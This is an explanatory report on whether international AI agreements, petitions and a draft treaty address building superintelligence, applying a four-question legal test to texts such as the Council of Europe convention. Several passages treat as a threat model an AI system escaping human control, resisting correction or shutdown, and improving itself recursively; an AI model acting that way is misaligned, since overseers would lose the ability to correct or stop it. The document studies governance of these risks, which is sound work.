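# International agreements on AI and the question of whether to build superintelligence

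## The documents and the question put to them

International agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) are texts that governments adopt together on how people should develop and use the technology. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the earliest of the well-known ones in 2019. Since then governments have added a treaty, a code of conduct for companies, and several United Nations resolutions and summit declarations. Lawyers call any such text an instrument, whether or not it is legally binding. At the 2026 high-level week of the UN General Assembly, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

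Over the same years, some companies began to work openly towards superintelligence, and Meta named a laboratory after it in 2025. This raises the building question, which is whether anyone should build superintelligence, on what conditions, and who decides.

### Superintelligence, and how near it may be

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word much the same meaning in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A chess program does not qualify, because it far exceeds the best humans at only one task. A system that could do most office work as well as a competent professional would not qualify either, because it would not far exceed the best humans. No system meets the definition as of early December 2026. Since September 2026, the Trump administration has used "Super Intelligence", with capitals, as its name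 for all AI, whatever its ability.

People who want a collective decision argue that if the builders of such a system lost control of it, the harm would cross borders, so one company or government should not take that risk for everyone. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a public appeal from 2025, warns that AI could soon far surpass human abilities and that meaningful human control will become harder to exert. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the UN in September 2026 that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", as AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported. A more practical argument is that a developer that holds back alone may only let its rivals overtake it. For this reason, employees of AI companies asked in a July 2026 letter for tools to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at once.

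The main objection is that a pause would hand China an advantage, which Fortune (2026) describes as a long-held belief in its report on the letter. On this view, a collective decision is worth having only if rivals would keep to it, and a country loses ground while it waits for one. Other opponents object to international control as such. At the General Assembly in September, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict controls, but even his demands start with national law rather than a treaty. He wants every country to license AI developers and halt the most dangerous work, in particular recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

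The urgency of the question depends partly on when superintelligence could arrive, and forecasters disagree about that by decades. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, shortened its forecasts only slightly in its second-quarter update of 2026, then sharply in November. The November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. It also says that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. A collective decision could bring about such a slowdown.

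The Forecasting Research Institute got much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). In April and May, it asked experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good prediction records, when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The disagreement with the other forecast is larger than the gap of some twenty years, because beating the 90th percentile is easier than beating top experts. Part of the gap may exist because the panel answered before the AI results of summer and autumn 2026.

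Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres, speaking at a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, urged member states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. A framework that took the full year would appear in late November 2027, about five weeks before the end of the period covered by the AI Futures Project's 35–65% estimate. If the median expert is right, governments have time for several rounds of treaty-making.

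### How states make commitments

A treaty is a written agreement that international law governs. It can be called a "convention", a "protocol" or a "pact", as long as the states meant it to create legal duties. These rules come mostly from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969).

After negotiators settle a treaty's text, it opens for signature. A state that signs shows that it intends to join but does not yet take on the treaty's duties, although under the Vienna Convention it must not act to defeat the treaty's object and purpose in the meantime. The state formally consents to be bound when it later ratifies the treaty, often after its parliament has approved the text. Even then, the duties do not apply until the treaty enters into force, which usually requires a minimum number of ratifications.

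The Council of Europe's AI convention shows how long it can take to get from signing a treaty to ratifying it. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the European Union (EU), and its convention is the first legally binding international treaty to focus on AI governance, according to CADE's *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention*. The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and the EU was among the first to sign (Eunews, 2024). The EU ratified it about twenty months later, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Canada signed in February 2025, but the Dutch government's register of treaties still showed no Canadian ratification in mid-2026 (Treaty Database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). At that point, Canada had declared an intention to join but had taken on almost no obligations.

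According to the encyclopaedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, five signatories must ratify this treaty before it can enter into force, and at least three of them must be member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Once both conditions are met, the convention enters into force on the first day of the month after three more months have passed. If the ratification that met both conditions came on 10 January, the three months would end on 10 April and the duties would begin on 1 May.

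Most of the other texts on AI are non-binding, meaning they state a political commitment but create no legal duty.

A recommendation is an international organisation's formal advice to its members. The OECD can also make decisions that bind its members, but for AI it chose a recommendation, which governments are expected to do their best to follow. Most UN General Assembly resolutions are also recommendations, although the Assembly can use resolutions to set up UN bodies. UN members have, however, agreed in the UN Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions. The Council's meeting on AI on 23 September 2026, at which three heads of AI companies spoke, was a briefing, which does not bind members.

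A code of conduct is a list of practices for companies to adopt voluntarily. Companies do not normally become parties to treaties, so the two main ways for governments to reach them directly are to pass national laws or to draw up a code and invite them to follow it.

A declaration is a joint statement, usually by leaders or ministers at the end of a meeting. Heads of government "sign" declarations and write "we commit" in them, but neither has the effect it would have in a treaty. The labels governments give these texts are a better guide to their status. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which leaders and company heads signed in November, is labelled a "diplomatic statement". The French presidency published the same text under the title *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) and labelled it a "press release". The French safety group CeSIA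 complained that the text lacks teeth, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. That is correct as a point of law, and it applies to every declaration on AI so far.

A non-binding text can still have effects. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 created no treaty duties, but states turned much of it into two binding covenants in 1966. A declaration can also give officials a mandate, or give critics a commitment to hold a government to. AlgeriaTech's *Why This Treaty Is Different from Everything Before It* takes the usual view that texts such as the G7's AI code can establish shared principles but cannot create legal obligations for states.

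### The documents

The table lists the texts by legal form and then by date. The last three rows are the leaders' statements of autumn 2026. The first appeared as a news item, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The last statement came out of the Barbados summit, which the UN co-hosted, as described in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

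| Document | Date | Issuing body | Legal force | Addressee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence | Adopted May 2024; open for signature from 5 September 2024 | Council of Europe | Treaty; binds those that ratify, once in force | States and the EU |
| OECD AI Principles | May 2019; revised May 2024 | OECD Council | Recommendation; non-binding | Governments, and organisations and people that develop or run AI |
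| Hiroshima Process guiding principles and code of conduct | 30 October 2023 | G7 leaders | Voluntary principles and code | Organisations that develop advanced AI, mainly companies |
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | Governments at the UK summit | Declaration; non-binding | States, with some appeals to companies |
| Seoul Declaration and Ministerial Statement | 21–22 May 2024 | Governments at the Seoul summit | Declarations; non-binding | Mainly states |
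| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | Companies, with the UK and South Korean governments | Voluntary pledges | Companies |
| Paris summit statement | 11 February 2025 | Governments at the Paris summit | Declaration; non-binding | Mainly states |
| New Delhi summit declaration | February 2026 | Governments at the New Delhi summit | Declaration; non-binding | Mainly states |
| Resolutions on AI, and the Global Digital Compact | March 2024 to August 2025 | UN General Assembly | Non-binding on states; can create UN bodies | Mainly UN member states |
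| A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 21 September 2026 | National leaders and ministers and the European Commission's president, led by Finland and Norway | Political statement; non-binding | Companies, governments, regional organisations and UN member states |
| Paris Call, also "Paris Declaration" | 9 November 2026 | National leaders and heads of AI companies | Political statement; non-binding | Both states and companies |
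| Bridgetown Call to Action | 23 November 2026 | Summit that the UN and Barbados co-hosted | Political statement; non-binding | Governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations |

The list excludes some well-known texts because governments did not adopt them together as an international agreement. The EU's AI Act is binding, but it is legislation for the EU's own market. Petitions and open letters come from citizens, scientists or company staff.

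### The claim

The claim at issue is that none of these documents addresses whether to build superintelligence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* makes a broader claim: "Concrete international agreements also do not yet exist." The Council of Europe's AI treaty had been open for signature for more than a year when that appeared, so whether the broader claim is fair depends on what counts as concrete. A reader could reject it and still accept the narrower one, since a binding treaty on AI may contain nothing about superintelligence.

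A document can answer the question of whether to build superintelligence briefly and in plain language. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, a civil-society text on Stop the Race to Replace Humans' campaign page *Say No To Reckless AI*, does so in one sentence. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. This covers whether to build and on what conditions, but not who would certify the consensus or measure the support, so it only partly answers who decides. A government text could give the opposite answer and permit the work under licence.

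Press coverage and campaign statements are a poor substitute for the texts. In its headline on the General Assembly week, the Future of Life Institute described world leaders as calling to rein in a "superintelligence race", but the title of the statement that leaders issued that Monday refers to frontier AI models. The claim was easier to make in August 2026 than now, because the last three documents in the table appeared within about nine weeks, after several leading developers had begun to warn publicly about their own systems.

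## How to tell whether a document addresses the building of superintelligence

An agreement can regulate AI in great detail and still leave open whether anyone should build superintelligence. A reader can find out by putting four questions to its text, in this order:

1. Does the text cover systems beyond human ability, by name or by description?
2. Does it reach development and training, or only sale and use?
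3. Does it forbid building such systems, permit it, or set conditions on it?
4. Does it assign the decision to anyone?

A document fully addresses whether to build superintelligence if it covers superintelligence, applies to its development, sets a rule on building it, and assigns the decision to someone. If it sets such a rule but leaves out who decides, it addresses the question in part. The document doesn't need legal force, so even a petition can meet these criteria.

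### What counts as a yes

Drafters can cover superintelligence without using the word. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on AI and legal personality, describes a possible law that would prohibit systems capable of "unrestricted self-learning, self-replication, or independent goal-formation". This would probably cover superintelligence, but it would also cover a fairly simple AI program that copies itself.

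A general definition of AI includes superintelligence, but that is weak evidence that a document addresses building it, since the same clauses apply to a spam filter. A rule that depends on how capable a system is provides stronger evidence. One example is a capability threshold, which is a level of AI ability that triggers extra duties, a halt or consultation. A treaty that required governments to consult one another before anyone trained a system better than the best scientists in every field would clearly cover superintelligence, whatever the drafters called it.

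Developers create a modern AI system mainly by training it, which means adjusting billions of numerical settings while running large amounts of data through specialised chips. Most product law applies later, when a company sells the product or a customer uses it. That is often good enough, because many products, such as toasters, harm nobody before they are sold. It may not be good enough for superintelligence if the danger is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system. Such a system could do harm from inside the laboratory. Whether or not that fear is justified, a rule that applies only from the point of sale does not settle whether anyone may build superintelligence.

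A condition counts as a rule on building superintelligence if a developer must meet it before building the system, as with a duty to get approval before training. A duty to publish test results afterwards does not count, because the system already exists by then. A document permits building only if it does so explicitly, as in a licensing scheme, so one that does not mention building leaves the question unanswered.

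The drafters can make the decision themselves by banning something outright, or they can leave it to an international body or to each government. Who decides matters most for conditional bans, because someone has to judge whether the conditions are met.

When a document fails the test, it is still useful to identify the provision that comes closest to answering whether to build superintelligence. Readers who think the test is too strict can then judge that provision for themselves.

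### When a text takes building for granted

A possible fifth result is that a text contains no rule on superintelligence but includes wording that makes sense only if someone builds it. For example, ministers might pledge to share the benefits of superintelligence fairly. They would be assuming that it will exist, even though they have not argued for building it and may never have discussed whether to. Officials who later write rules based on the pledge will probably make the same assumption.

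A reader can check whether a clause depends on superintelligence being built by rereading it as if a ban were already in force. A pledge to share the benefits of superintelligence would then have nothing to apply to. A pledge to test powerful models before release would still apply to every model the ban allowed, so it does not depend on whether superintelligence is built.

Some documents say only that governments expect AI to keep becoming more advanced, without mentioning an upper limit. This vaguer wording is weaker evidence that a document takes a position on whether to build superintelligence. Its literal meaning includes superintelligence, but the drafters may have been thinking only of next year's models.

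A document that takes the building of superintelligence for granted also does less than one that permits it. It gives nobody a right to build, and a government that signed it could support a ban the following year without breaking a promise.

### Two treaties that ban making something

It helps to try the test on treaties that do decide whether people may make something, because a test that always returned "no" would be useless. Under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, each party undertakes never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. The convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. It has 189 states parties, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs.

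The article describes the weapons it covers as germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, and equipment for delivering them. This wording lets a laboratory grow a dangerous germ to make a vaccine but not to make a weapon. "Develop" is the first act the article forbids, so the ban applies long before anyone uses a weapon. The parties decided on the ban in the treaty itself, and no committee can license an exception. Under Article IV, each state must also prevent such work on its territory, which extends the ban to companies and private laboratories.

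A state can still withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. States can also cheat, as the Soviet Union did when it ran a large secret weapons programme after joining. The test measures only what governments have agreed to, not whether they comply.

The Council of Europe's ban on human cloning is a closer comparison for superintelligence than the ban on biological weapons, because biological weapons already existed when governments banned them and human clones did not. The *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998) describes human cloning in its preamble as something that "may become a technical possibility". Article 1 prohibits any "intervention seeking to create" a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. Because of the word "seeking", a laboratory would break the rule even if its attempt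 failed. Article 2 removes exceptions that the parent convention would otherwise allow.

The protocol lets each state define "human being" in its own law, according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol* (1998), and that definition could matter for cloned embryos. The report also places the cloning of cells and tissue outside the ban, so governments could stop one use of a technique without restricting the rest of the field. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence hope to do something similar for AI, but the line is harder to draw because nobody can reliably predict before training what an AI system will be able to do, whereas a genetic test can identify a clone.

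Nineteen countries signed the Council of Europe protocol on its first day, as Jeremy Laurance reported in The Independent (1998). Britain did not, because it had not signed the parent convention. The protocol's ban took effect on 1 March 2001, but only for states that had ratified it. Denmark and Estonia both signed on the first day. Estonia ratified in 2002, but the Dutch Treaty Database lists no Danish ratification.

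### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known text that applies the same idea to AI is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a one-sentence petition from October 2025 that had 71,390 signatures by July 2026. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once two conditions hold. There must be "strong public buy-in", and scientists must broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably". The Pro-Human AI Declaration has nearly the same conditions.

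A note above the sentence describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The Statement names and describes superintelligence, covers its development, and sets a rule, which is a ban with two conditions for ending it. It does not assign the decision to anyone. The institute published a US poll alongside the Statement, in which 64% of respondents opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. But the Statement does not specify what poll result would count as buy-in, or whether people outside the United States would also have to agree.

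A council of experts could judge whether the scientific condition is met. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an arrangement in which governments appoint the experts and relax limits on AI only with the council's approval. But a government might weigh the risks differently from its experts, for instance by worrying more about unemployment than about AI systems escaping control. It would then see the council as a limit on its sovereignty and might refuse to join.

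Finke surveyed a group of arms control and environmental treaties, including the Biological Weapons Convention, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly deal with a single state that wants to leave. An AI treaty could end on a fixed date, which everyone can verify, but the date may have no connection to how dangerous AI is by then. Progress in safety research would be a more relevant criterion, though much harder to verify. Finke recommends combining the two approaches, with a fixed initial period and a new organisation that sets the conditions for what follows.

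Signatories differ in how they describe the Statement. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Yoshua Bengio, another prominent AI researcher who signed, spoke of what is needed to "safely advance toward superintelligence". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, takes it to mean roughly that, under present conditions, nobody should do anything with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. Russell is right that the ban could end, but the Statement uses the word "prohibition", so Mowshowitz's reading is closer to the wording. For this test, the Statement counts as a conditional ban.

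### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The Statement leaves out how a ban would work. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, propose a plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The paper appears in the 2026 proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, and a longer 2025 version includes draft articles of the agreement in an appendix. No government has adopted them.

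Article I of the draft bars parties from developing or deploying superintelligence "by any means", or seeking to do so. Article II defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the draft relies on limits that inspectors can measure. Anyone who trains AI beyond those limits without authorisation counts as trying to build superintelligence.

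The limits apply to the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal unless the treaty's technical body grants an exception, for example for medical technology. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors before training. Below 10²², anyone may train freely. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier when the treaty was drafted, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The ban would therefore begin well short of superintelligence, at a level that companies had already passed. The treaty's drafters chose this margin deliberately, though they would prefer to limit ability directly if anyone could predict it before training.

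To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. The rule would hardly affect hobbyists, and a secret project using a cluster just under the limit would be very slow.

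The draft also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues concede is "normally a bad idea". They include the restriction because better methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need about 1.2 × 10²² in four years, barely above the level at which monitoring starts. A limit on computation alone would soon stop working, so the parties would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or lets it be trained with much less computation. Work on specific uses, such as drug discovery, could continue.

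An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would decide by consensus, so either country could block a change and the two together could amend the treaty. Other governments could recommend amendments, but the Council would not have to adopt them. The treaty would allow parties to sabotage or bomb AI hardware as a last resort, including in countries that never joined. A state could withdraw with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its larger chip clusters.

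The paper suggests several possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a years-long record of success in alignment research (the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. It leaves the details open, and the conditions do not appear in the draft's articles. The draft is therefore very clear about who decides whether to lift the restrictions, but much less clear about what would persuade them to do so.

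Scher and colleagues admit to large costs:

- People would go without useful abilities that future AI might have had.
- The United States would give up its technological lead.
- Inspections could leak military or commercial secrets.
- Industry and financial markets would lose money.
- Governments could abuse powers to monitor chips and track researchers, although the authors think that a private race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule.

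They also admit that covert projects or new methods that need far less computation could make the plan fail, and that governments do not yet have the political will for it. They accept these drawbacks because they consider a race to superintelligence more dangerous.

Even this paper contains a trace of the fifth result. Its conclusion expresses the hope that superintelligence, "when eventually developed", will benefit humanity. In a document with no rule on building superintelligence, that phrase would suggest that the drafters assumed it would be built. Here Article I plainly outweighs the phrase, and the paper proposes that construction wait, perhaps for decades.

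The results for the four texts are as follows. For the two treaties, the test concerns weapons and clones instead of superintelligence.

| Text | Coverage | Development | Rule on building | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | By description | Included | Ban | The parties, in the treaty itself |
| Cloning protocol | By description | Included, even failed attempts | Ban | The parties; each defines "human being" |
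| Statement on Superintelligence | By name and description | Included | Ban until two conditions hold | Nobody specified |
| Draft agreement | By name, description and amount of training | Included, with some research | Ban, with approval for medium-scale training | United States and China |

### Common mistakes

Searching a document only for the word "superintelligence" can miss relevant provisions. Article IV of the draft agreement bans large-scale training without mentioning superintelligence, just as Article 1 of the cloning protocol does not contain the word "cloning". The search can also produce false hits, as in US documents that use "Super Intelligence" for all AI. It is safer to search for several terms, such as "frontier", "advanced", "general-purpose" and "human control", and then read the definitions and duties in full.

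Another mistake is to read a preamble as a duty. A preamble is the opening part of a treaty, where governments give their reasons. In the preamble to the draft agreement, the parties are "alarmed" that superintelligence could kill everyone and affirm that urgent action is needed to prevent it. If negotiators kept those lines and deleted the articles, the treaty would still sound drastic, but no party would have to do anything. A preamble does, however, help lawyers interpret the articles under the Vienna Convention. Similarly, in non-binding declarations, leaders "recognise" or "note" a danger in some paragraphs and "commit" to act in others.

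Press summaries can change the meaning of even a one-sentence text. The Jakarta Post's *AI experts, politicians urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) suggests in its headline that the signatories of the Statement want to stop for good, although they set conditions for lifting the ban. The article also attributes to the Statement a line from the organisers' press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026), which the institute first issued at the launch in 2025. In the release, the ban lasts until the technology "is reliably safe and controllable". The Statement itself requires scientists to agree that development will be safe, which they could do before anyone had built a system to examine.

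The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* misquotes the same condition, printing "can be developed safely" in place of "will be done safely". If scientists agreed that a safe method exists but expected companies in a hurry not to use it, the misquoted condition would be met but the actual one would not. Official explanations also need to be read with care. The Council of Europe warns in its report on the cloning protocol that the report is not an authoritative interpretation.

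Confusing limits on use with limits on development is the mistake that matters most for AI. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes a ban that would last until superintelligence "can be deployed safely", which makes the condition sound as if it concerns release. Arms control treaties have treated use and development separately. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited only the use of biological weapons, and a treaty against developing them did not enter into force until 1975. A later protocol on blinding laser weapons forbids states to use or transfer them but, as Scher and colleagues point out, does not try to stop anyone from testing or making them. An AI treaty modeled on that protocol could forbid armies to use superintelligence and still let any government build it.

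## What the Council of Europe convention requires

The Council of Europe AI convention's provision on bans concerns the use of a technology, as does the protocol on blinding lasers. But the drafters wanted the treaty as a whole to cover AI systems from first design to final shutdown, so whether the provision could apply to building superintelligence needs closer analysis. Articles 1 to 26 of the official text (Council of Europe, 2024) contain the duties, and the last ten articles cover procedures such as signature and withdrawal.

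The treaty's aim, set out in Article 1, is to make activities within the lifecycle of AI systems "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". This is a standard for what people do with AI of any kind. The explanatory report published with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) says that the drafters did not intend to regulate "artificial intelligence technologies as such". It also says that no provision creates new human rights obligations, because the treaty applies existing ones to a new technology. The report is not an authoritative interpretation, but these remarks count against reading the treaty as a decision about superintelligence.

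### Which systems and which stages

Article 2 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that may affect the physical world or a virtual one. The drafters took the definition from the OECD, which had revised it in November 2023. It covers superintelligence as well as far simpler systems. The article adds that AI systems vary in their autonomy and in how much they adapt after deployment, but none of the treaty's duties depends on how capable a system is.

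Article 2 leaves out two ideas from earlier drafts. The definition in the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2023) referred to functions that people associate with human intelligence, which set a minimum level of ability but no maximum. Six months later, the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) would have let the parties jointly reinterpret the definition as technology developed. The Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020) had given a reason to prefer a broad definition, warning that a technically precise one might soon be obsolete, but it also warned that countries might apply a vague one in different ways.

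The treaty does not define "lifecycle". The drafters left the term open on purpose, since the stages may change with the technology, but the explanatory report gives eight examples:

1. planning and design
2. collecting and processing data
3. development, including building a model or adjusting an existing one
4. testing
5. supply
6. deployment
7. operation and monitoring
8. retirement

Training a new model belongs to the third stage, so the treaty appears to cover the activity that matters most for superintelligence. However, Article 3 exempts national defence and much research on systems not yet available outside the laboratory.

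### What each party has to do

The table summarises the main duties in Articles 4 to 16. It omits Article 6 because that article only introduces the principles in Articles 7 to 13, which each party must implement in a way that suits its legal system.

| Article | What each party must do |
|---|---|
| 4. Human rights | Keep AI activities consistent with its existing human rights obligations |
| 5. Democracy | Try to prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions and courts, and protect public debate |
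| 7. Dignity and autonomy | Respect human dignity and people's ability to make their own choices |
| 8. Transparency and oversight | Set requirements that suit the risk, including for identifying AI-generated content |
| 9. Accountability | Make sure that someone is answerable for harm to human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
| 10. Equality | Respect equality and the ban on discrimination, and work to overcome inequalities |
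| 11. Privacy | Protect privacy and personal data |
| 12. Reliability | Promote reliable AI, for instance through quality and security requirements |
| 13. Safe innovation | Enable supervised settings for developing and testing AI, which the treaty only calls on parties to do |
| 14. Remedies | Give people information and a way to complain when AI violates their rights |
| 15. Procedural safeguards | Guarantee safeguards where AI significantly affects rights, and try to have people told when they are dealing with AI |
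| 16. Risk management | Identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks, and consider bans on certain uses |

Suppose a city's housing office wants AI to rank applicants for flats. Under Article 16, the government must have measures that require the office to assess and document the risks and, where appropriate, test the system before first using it. If the system significantly affects applicants' rights, Article 14 entitles a rejected applicant to enough information to contest the decision and to a way to complain to an authority. Where relevant, the applicant must also be able to contest the use of the system itself.

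These duties suit a housing office assessing applicants better than a company training a superintelligence, because training involves no applicant and no decision to contest. If the system escaped human control, a right to complain afterwards would be of little use. Article 16(1)'s duty to prevent risks is more relevant because it applies before any harm occurs, but each government chooses its own preventive measures.

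The drafters' commentary on Article 15, in the explanatory report, comes closest to a safeguard against loss of control. It recommends human oversight where AI makes or substantially informs decisions that affect human rights. Where appropriate, this oversight should guarantee that the system responds to its human operator and has constraints that "cannot be overridden by the system itself". If nobody knew how to build such constraints for superintelligence, a government that followed this advice would have to keep superintelligence away from those decisions, but could still let a company build it. The passage is only commentary, and Article 15 itself does not mention such constraints.

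Governments have wide freedom in how they carry out the duties. Most of the articles require them to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a country whose laws already meet the requirement may not have to change anything. According to the explanatory report, the measures can include administrative guidance and steps with no legal force. Each party also decides for itself which effects on human rights are "significant" enough to trigger Articles 14 and 15. The drafters justify this flexibility by pointing to the parties' different legal systems and the wide range of uses of AI. That argument is reasonable for housing and policing, where countries already have different rules, but it is weaker for a danger that would cross borders, because one country's strict rules would not protect it from another's lenient ones.

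### Article 16(4)

Article 16(4) is the treaty provision that comes closest to addressing whether to build superintelligence. Each party "shall assess the need" for a moratorium, a ban or "other appropriate measures" against uses of AI systems that it considers incompatible with respect for human rights, the functioning of democracy or the rule of law.

The word "shall" creates a legal duty, but only to make an assessment. A government that studied a ban carefully and decided against it would have complied. On a literal reading, the duty begins only when the government itself considers a use incompatible with those values. If it saw nothing wrong with facial recognition in public squares, it would not have to assess a ban, even if every other party had already imposed one. The Council of Europe confirms in the explanatory report that each party judges both whether a use is incompatible and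 whether a ban is the right response.

The report also says that a government should consider a ban only if it finds that a particular use poses an unacceptable risk, and that it may first look for other ways to reduce that risk. Any ban should include a review procedure so that the government can lift it once the risk has fallen far enough or better safeguards exist. The report also stresses the importance of consulting the public. Such a ban would resemble the conditional one in the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Officials could use most of the same procedure to impose the *Statement*'s ban, but they would need a different legal basis if "uses" does not include building a system.

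### How development dropped out of the clause

Earlier documents went further than Article 16(4). According to the commentary *The Council of Europe's Feasibility Study on AI*, the 2020 study recommended that states consider extra restrictions on AI applications with significant or unknown risks if existing law offered no adequate safeguards, including a ban or moratorium where essential. The mention of unknown risks is relevant to superintelligence because people who worry about it often argue that nobody can know beforehand how it would behave.

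In December 2021 the committee behind that study adopted its proposals for a treaty, which became the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022). The committee wrote that an international framework should regulate "if and on what conditions" organisations may develop, design and apply AI systems that could endanger human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That is very close to the question of whether to build superintelligence. The committee recommended that the treaty allow bans on applications with unacceptable risks, and that governments also consider bans on research and development of certain systems. But its examples were systems that identify people or infer their emotions from their bodies, and social scoring (rating people to decide their access to services). It also wanted research and development to be free as a general rule.

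A new committee then began to negotiate the treaty, and its chair proposed a first text in June 2022, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2022). Article 13 of that draft required each party to make it legally possible to ban AI systems that posed an unacceptable risk, if no other measure could reduce the risk. Article 18 required efficient procedures for a ban on the "design, development and application" of such a system. A government that considered superintelligence unacceptably dangerous could have relied on these articles to stop a company from building it, but they would not have forced any government to reach that conclusion. Article 14 also banned a few practices outright, including some forms of social scoring, whereas the final treaty bans nothing outright.

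The revised draft of January 2023 limited the possible bans to "certain applications" of AI, which the July draft changed to "certain uses". The July draft still required parties to put mechanisms for a ban in place. So did the December 2023 draft from the Council of Europe (2023), but all of Article 16 was in square brackets, which negotiators use to mark wording they have not yet agreed on. The committee finished its work in March 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*. By then, the duty to create mechanisms had become a duty to assess whether a ban is needed. The December draft also covered practices that "are considered incompatible" with human rights without specifying who decides this, but the final text leaves the decision to each party.

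### Whether "uses" can include building

Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty's words take their ordinary meaning, read in context and in the light of the treaty's purpose. A lawyer could argue from that purpose that Article 16(4) covers building AI systems as well as using them. The convention is meant to protect human rights throughout an AI system's lifecycle, and Article 16(1) requires parties to prevent risks as well as respond to harm. If the danger arises while a company is building a system, a power to ban only its later use would come too late. On this view, if nobody could make a use safe, a ban on building the system would be an "appropriate measure" in respect of that use.

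A better argument is that a company is using an AI system, in the ordinary sense of "using", when it has its current model write code and run experiments for the next one. A party could therefore consider a ban on using AI to create more capable AI, which would restrict recursive self-improvement and might block one of the main routes to superintelligence. The party would first have to conclude that this use is incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and it would also have to show that the research exemption does not apply.

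The treaty's preamble counts against reading "uses" in Article 16(4) to include development. It lists the "design, development, use and decommissioning" of AI systems, so the drafters treated development and use as different things. The French text of the article has *utilisations*, which is no broader than the English word, and the explanatory report refers to "a particular use" of an AI system when it discusses bans. Lawyers may also consult the drafting history to confirm a treaty's meaning, and an earlier version, the Zero Draft, covered development explicitly. That history is not conclusive, since the Zero Draft was the chair's proposal and governments may never have voted on that point. Even so, it is hard to argue that "uses" includes an activity that an earlier draft named separately.

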